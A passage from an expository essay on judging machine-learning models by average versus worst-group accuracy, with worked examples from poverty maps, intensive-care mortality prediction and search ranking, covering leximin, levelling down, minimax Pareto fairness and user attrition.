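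$$r_g(h) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[\lVert \delta - p_g(X)\rVert^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_g\left[\lVert p_g(X) - h(X)\rVert^2\right]$$

where *X* is the input, δ has a 1 for the true label and a 0 for every other label, and $p_g(X)$ contains the true probability of each label in that group, given the input. The first term is the lowest error that any model can reach with these inputs. The second is the avoidable part.

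Suppose that 30% of the villages with a certain kind of image are poor. A model that predicts 30% for all of them has an error of 0.42, and no model that uses only the images can do better. A model that predicts 50% has an error of 0.50, of which 0.08 is avoidable. To get below 0.42, a developer needs other inputs, such as phone records.

Reducing avoidable error requires a trade-off between groups only when the same input calls for different predictions in two groups and doesn't identify which group it comes from. Suppose a metal roof means an 80% chance that a place is wealthy in one country and a 30% chance in another, and such roofs are equally common in both. A model that isn't given the country has to make the same prediction for both. With equal weights, the best prediction is 55%. If the second country has four times the weight, the best prediction is 40%, which reduces the error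 there and raises it in the first country. A model that is also given the country can predict 80% in the first and 30% in the second, with no avoidable error in either.

Reweighting groups, as Group DRO does, therefore only moves this kind of error between them, while additional information can remove it. This may partly explain why adding coordinates improved PovertyMap's worst-group score and Group DRO did not.

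### Small groups and gains elsewhere

When models are ranked by worst-group accuracy, a very small group can determine the ranking. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 85% to 90% for a group of 990,000 people and lowers it from 80% to 79% for a group of 10,000. The new model makes 49,500 fewer errors in the large group and 100 more in the small one, but the old model still has the higher worst-group accuracy. With a small test sample, noise alone could produce that one-point difference.

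A minimum group size avoids some of these cases, but it conflicts with the ethical premise, since an error harms a person just as much if their group is small. The better justification for a minimum is that a tiny group's score is too uncertain to use for choosing a model. This uncertainty is a reason to collect more data on the group, not to assume that the model serves it well.

Models are hardest to compare by their worst group when every user or query is its own group. Diaz scored search systems from a 2021 competition by their worst query, and 83% of the entries tied. Nearly every system fails completely on at least one query, so the lowest score is often zero.

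The minimum also stays the same when a model improves for everyone except the worst group. In one of Diaz's examples, system A gives three users scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and system B gives them 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The minimum is 0.1 for both, although A is better for one user and worse for nobody. Diaz recommends a refinement called leximin, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced. Leximin compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. It selects system A because A's second-lowest score is higher. In Diaz's experiments, ranking systems by leximin instead of the average moved one from 6th place to 36th and another from 31st to 9th.

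Leximin only breaks ties between models whose worst groups do equally well, so the smallest gain for the worst group still outweighs any loss to the others. It ranks group accuracies of 61%, 62% and 62% above accuracies of 60%, 90% and 90%. Few people would agree with that ranking, even if they think the worst group deserves priority.

Martinez and colleagues give a real example with a large trade-off. They predicted from clinical notes whether patients in intensive care would die, and divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and survival. The smallest group had 0.4% of the patients.

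| Training | Average over patients | Mean of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Groups sampled equally | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Lowest possible worst-group error | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |

Equal sampling lowered average performance by 10.1 points and raised worst-group performance by 47.8. Training for the worst group lowered the average by another 3.2 points and raised the worst group by another 5.8. A hospital could reasonably choose equal sampling but decide against training for the worst group, particularly if false alarms take up staff time that other patients need.

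An agency can allow for such judgements by setting a minimum acceptable score for every group and choosing the model with the highest average among those that meet it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes minimum rates of this kind. From the table, the agency would choose equal sampling if the minimum were 60% and training for the worst group if it were 70%. It has to base the minimum on the decision at hand, for example on the accuracy at which a prediction is more useful than none. If no model meets the minimum for some group, the agency should use another method there, such as a survey.

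### Levelling down

Raising the lowest score is a different aim from making all scores equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that aiming for equal scores can lead to levelling down, in which developers make a model worse for the better-served group without helping anyone else.

Their example is a model that screens patients for lung cancer risk and misses a larger share of cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it finds 60% of cases among Black patients and 80% among white patients. Developers raise the detection rate for Black patients to 70% by flagging more uncertain cases, but going further would cause too many false alarms. They could still close the gap by lowering the rate for white patients to 70%. The model would then miss 100 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

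This last step leaves the lowest score at 70%, so a developer who wants to raise that score has no reason to take the step. But judging by the lowest score alone gives no reason to avoid it either. Leximin would rule the step out, as would using the average as a second criterion.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, levelling down results naturally from maximizing accuracy under a requirement of equality. Changing the predictions that the model is least sure about meets the requirement with the least loss of accuracy, and both groups have such predictions. Using standard examples from two popular software toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, they found that the methods raised the score of the worse-served group but lowered that of the better-served one. Developers who report only the difference between groups would not notice the drop, which is another reason to publish each group's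 score.

Martinez and colleagues avoid levelling down with a rule they call minimax Pareto fairness. They consider only Pareto-optimal models, meaning that no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for one. From these they choose the model *h*\* whose highest group error is lowest. No model with equal errors can then be better for any group. If $h_{\text{eq}}$ has the same error in every group, that error is also its highest, so for every group *g*

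$$r_g(h^*) \ \le\ \max_k r_k(h^*) \ \le\ \max_k r_k(h_{\text{eq}}) \ =\ r_g(h_{\text{eq}})$$

When Martinez and colleagues corrected their intensive care model to bring the groups' accuracies closer together, the largest gap between groups fell from 17.1 to 11.4 percentage points. But accuracy in the worst group did not improve (72.6% before, 72.0% after), and average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%.

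Someone who values equality for its own sake might accept that loss. Martinez and colleagues leave the decision to policymakers. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers can rarely justify the loss in practice, especially in medicine, where accuracy is valuable in itself.

Levelling down makes a better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. An example is making the map less accurate in towns until it matches the accuracy in villages. If a cash programme with a fixed budget moves aid from wealthier towns to poor villages it had missed, the towns lose, but this isn't levelling down because the villages gain.

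### Users who leave

A developer who cares only about the average may still have a reason to protect the worst group, because people whom a service treats badly may stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a model that a company repeatedly retrains on data from its current users, such as a speech recognizer. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group *k* in round *t*, then

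$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(R_k^{(t)}\right) + b_k$$

where $R_k^{(t)}$ is the group's error, ν is the fraction of users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of new users. The fraction who stay falls as the error rises.

Suppose a fraction $1-R_k$ of group $k$'s users stay each round, where $R_k$ is the group's error and does not change. If $b_k$ new users join each round, the group settles at $b_k/R_k$ users, where departures equal arrivals. If two groups each gain 1,000 users per round and have errors of 10% and 40%, they start at 1,000 users each and settle at 10,000 and 2,500. The second group's share of users falls from a half to a fifth. The average error over current users falls from 25% to 16%, so a company that tracked only this average would see progress even though the model had not improved for anyone.

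Retraining makes the problem worse because standard training weights each group by its share of the data. As a group shrinks, its error tends to rise and more of its users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

It can begin even when both groups are the same size and equally well served. Suppose a model has to give everyone the same number, and the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. With equal groups, a prediction of 0 minimizes the average squared error, and both groups have an error of 1. If chance raises the second group's share to 51%, the best prediction moves to 0.02. That group's error falls to 0.96, and the other's rises to 1.04. If the fraction who stay is $e^{-R}$, the function Hashimoto and colleagues use for this example, the second group's share rises to about 51.1% in the next round. Its lead keeps growing, at first by about 10%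 per round. In a classification example with two initially equal groups, one group supplied almost none of the data after 500 rounds.

Minimizing the higher of the two group errors would keep the prediction at 0 regardless of the groups' shares, and the groups would return to equal size. Hashimoto and colleagues connect this result to Rawls's claim that his principle is stable over time because minorities have reason to support it.

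Their own method needs no group labels, only a lower bound on the smallest group's share. It considers every reweighting of the examples within a set limit and minimizes the highest average loss among them. In a test of a text autocomplete system with paid online workers, it improved satisfaction among minority users. But the method gives more weight to any example with a high loss, so it can emphasize examples with unavoidable errors instead of a badly served group. Its upper bound on each group's error is tighter when losses differ more between groups than within them.

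The argument applies only if users can leave and the developer trains on data from those who stay. Patients in intensive care can't choose another model, so the case for protecting them has to come from the ethical premise. The same is true of poverty maps, because surveys determine which places are in the training data, regardless of whether villages are satisfied with the map.

### Three uses of a poverty map

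An agency can only choose between average and worst-group scores once it knows which error matters for its decision. The same map needs different scores for different uses:

| Use | Score to choose by | Score that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking all places in a country | Share of the poorest places found within the programme's budget, overall and by group | Correlation within the worst group |
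| Choosing among rural villages | The same share, or the rank correlation, among villages in that country | Correlation over all places |
| Estimating a national mean | Mean signed error, weighted by population | Any correlation |

When a national programme ranks all places together, it compares towns with villages, so the evaluation should credit a model for telling them apart. The overall rank correlation is a reasonable first guide, but the hit rate at the programme's budget is better because it counts only errors that change who receives aid. The hit rate depends on the size of the budget and of the areas. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, the same type of model found 86% of Sri Lanka's 25 poorest divisional secretariat divisions, which are subdivisions of districts, but only 55% of the 100 poorest of its smallest units. These percentages count every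 area equally, so a programme that aims to reach as many poor people as possible should also weight the areas by population.

The ethical premise still applies to a national programme, but the relevant score for each group is the share of its poor places that receive aid. In Aiken and colleagues' simulation for the Philippines, urban places received only about two thirds of the aid due to them, so even if every urban place selected was poor, the programme missed about a third of the poor urban places. This can't be seen from the national hit rate or the correlation among urban places.

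Urban and rural may also be the wrong groups to check. In Sri Lanka, prediction errors were 10.8% larger for the third of units whose wealth differed most from their neighbours' than for the third whose wealth differed least. The units that differed most include poor places surrounded by richer ones, which a programme could easily miss, but they also include rich places surrounded by poorer ones, so the 10.8% figure does not measure how many poor places would be missed.

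A programme that chooses only among villages should judge the model by its rural score, even if the model scores lower on another group. In Sri Lanka, the model ranked urban units much less accurately than rural ones, so the worst-group score would understate how useful the map is for villages. The overall correlation can overstate that usefulness because it also reflects how well the model separates villages from towns, which a rural programme does not need.

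The worst-group score becomes useful again if the agency must choose a model before it knows where in the country the programme will run. In the test that held out one Sri Lankan province at a time, the lowest hit rate for any province was 46%. If the programme could start in any province, that is the only hit rate the agency can rely on, and only if conditions have not changed since the test.

**Estimating a national mean.** Here the order of places is irrelevant, and errors in opposite directions cancel. If $q_g$ is a group's share of the population and $b_g$ is its mean signed error (prediction minus true value), the error in the national mean is

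$$\sum_g q_g\, b_g$$

A model that predicted the correct urban mean for every urban place and the correct rural mean for every rural place would get the national mean exactly right, but it could not rank any two villages. Conversely, a model's predictions could correlate highly with the true values in both groups and still be off by a large constant.

The mix of rural and urban places also affects the error in a country's estimated mean wealth. Suppose a model's predictions are on average 0.2 too high for rural places and 0.2 too low for urban ones. The errors cancel in a country that is half rural, but in one that is 80% rural, the estimated mean is 0.12 too high, so the country looks richer than it is. Surveying more places to test the model would measure this bias more precisely but would not reduce it. An agency that knows the country's rural share and has reliable estimates of both signed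 errors can subtract the bias.

Aiken and colleagues mention statistics for regions within a country as another use of these maps. If the agency publishes a separate mean for each region, errors in different regions do not cancel. The relevant worst-group score is then the largest signed error in any region, positive or negative.
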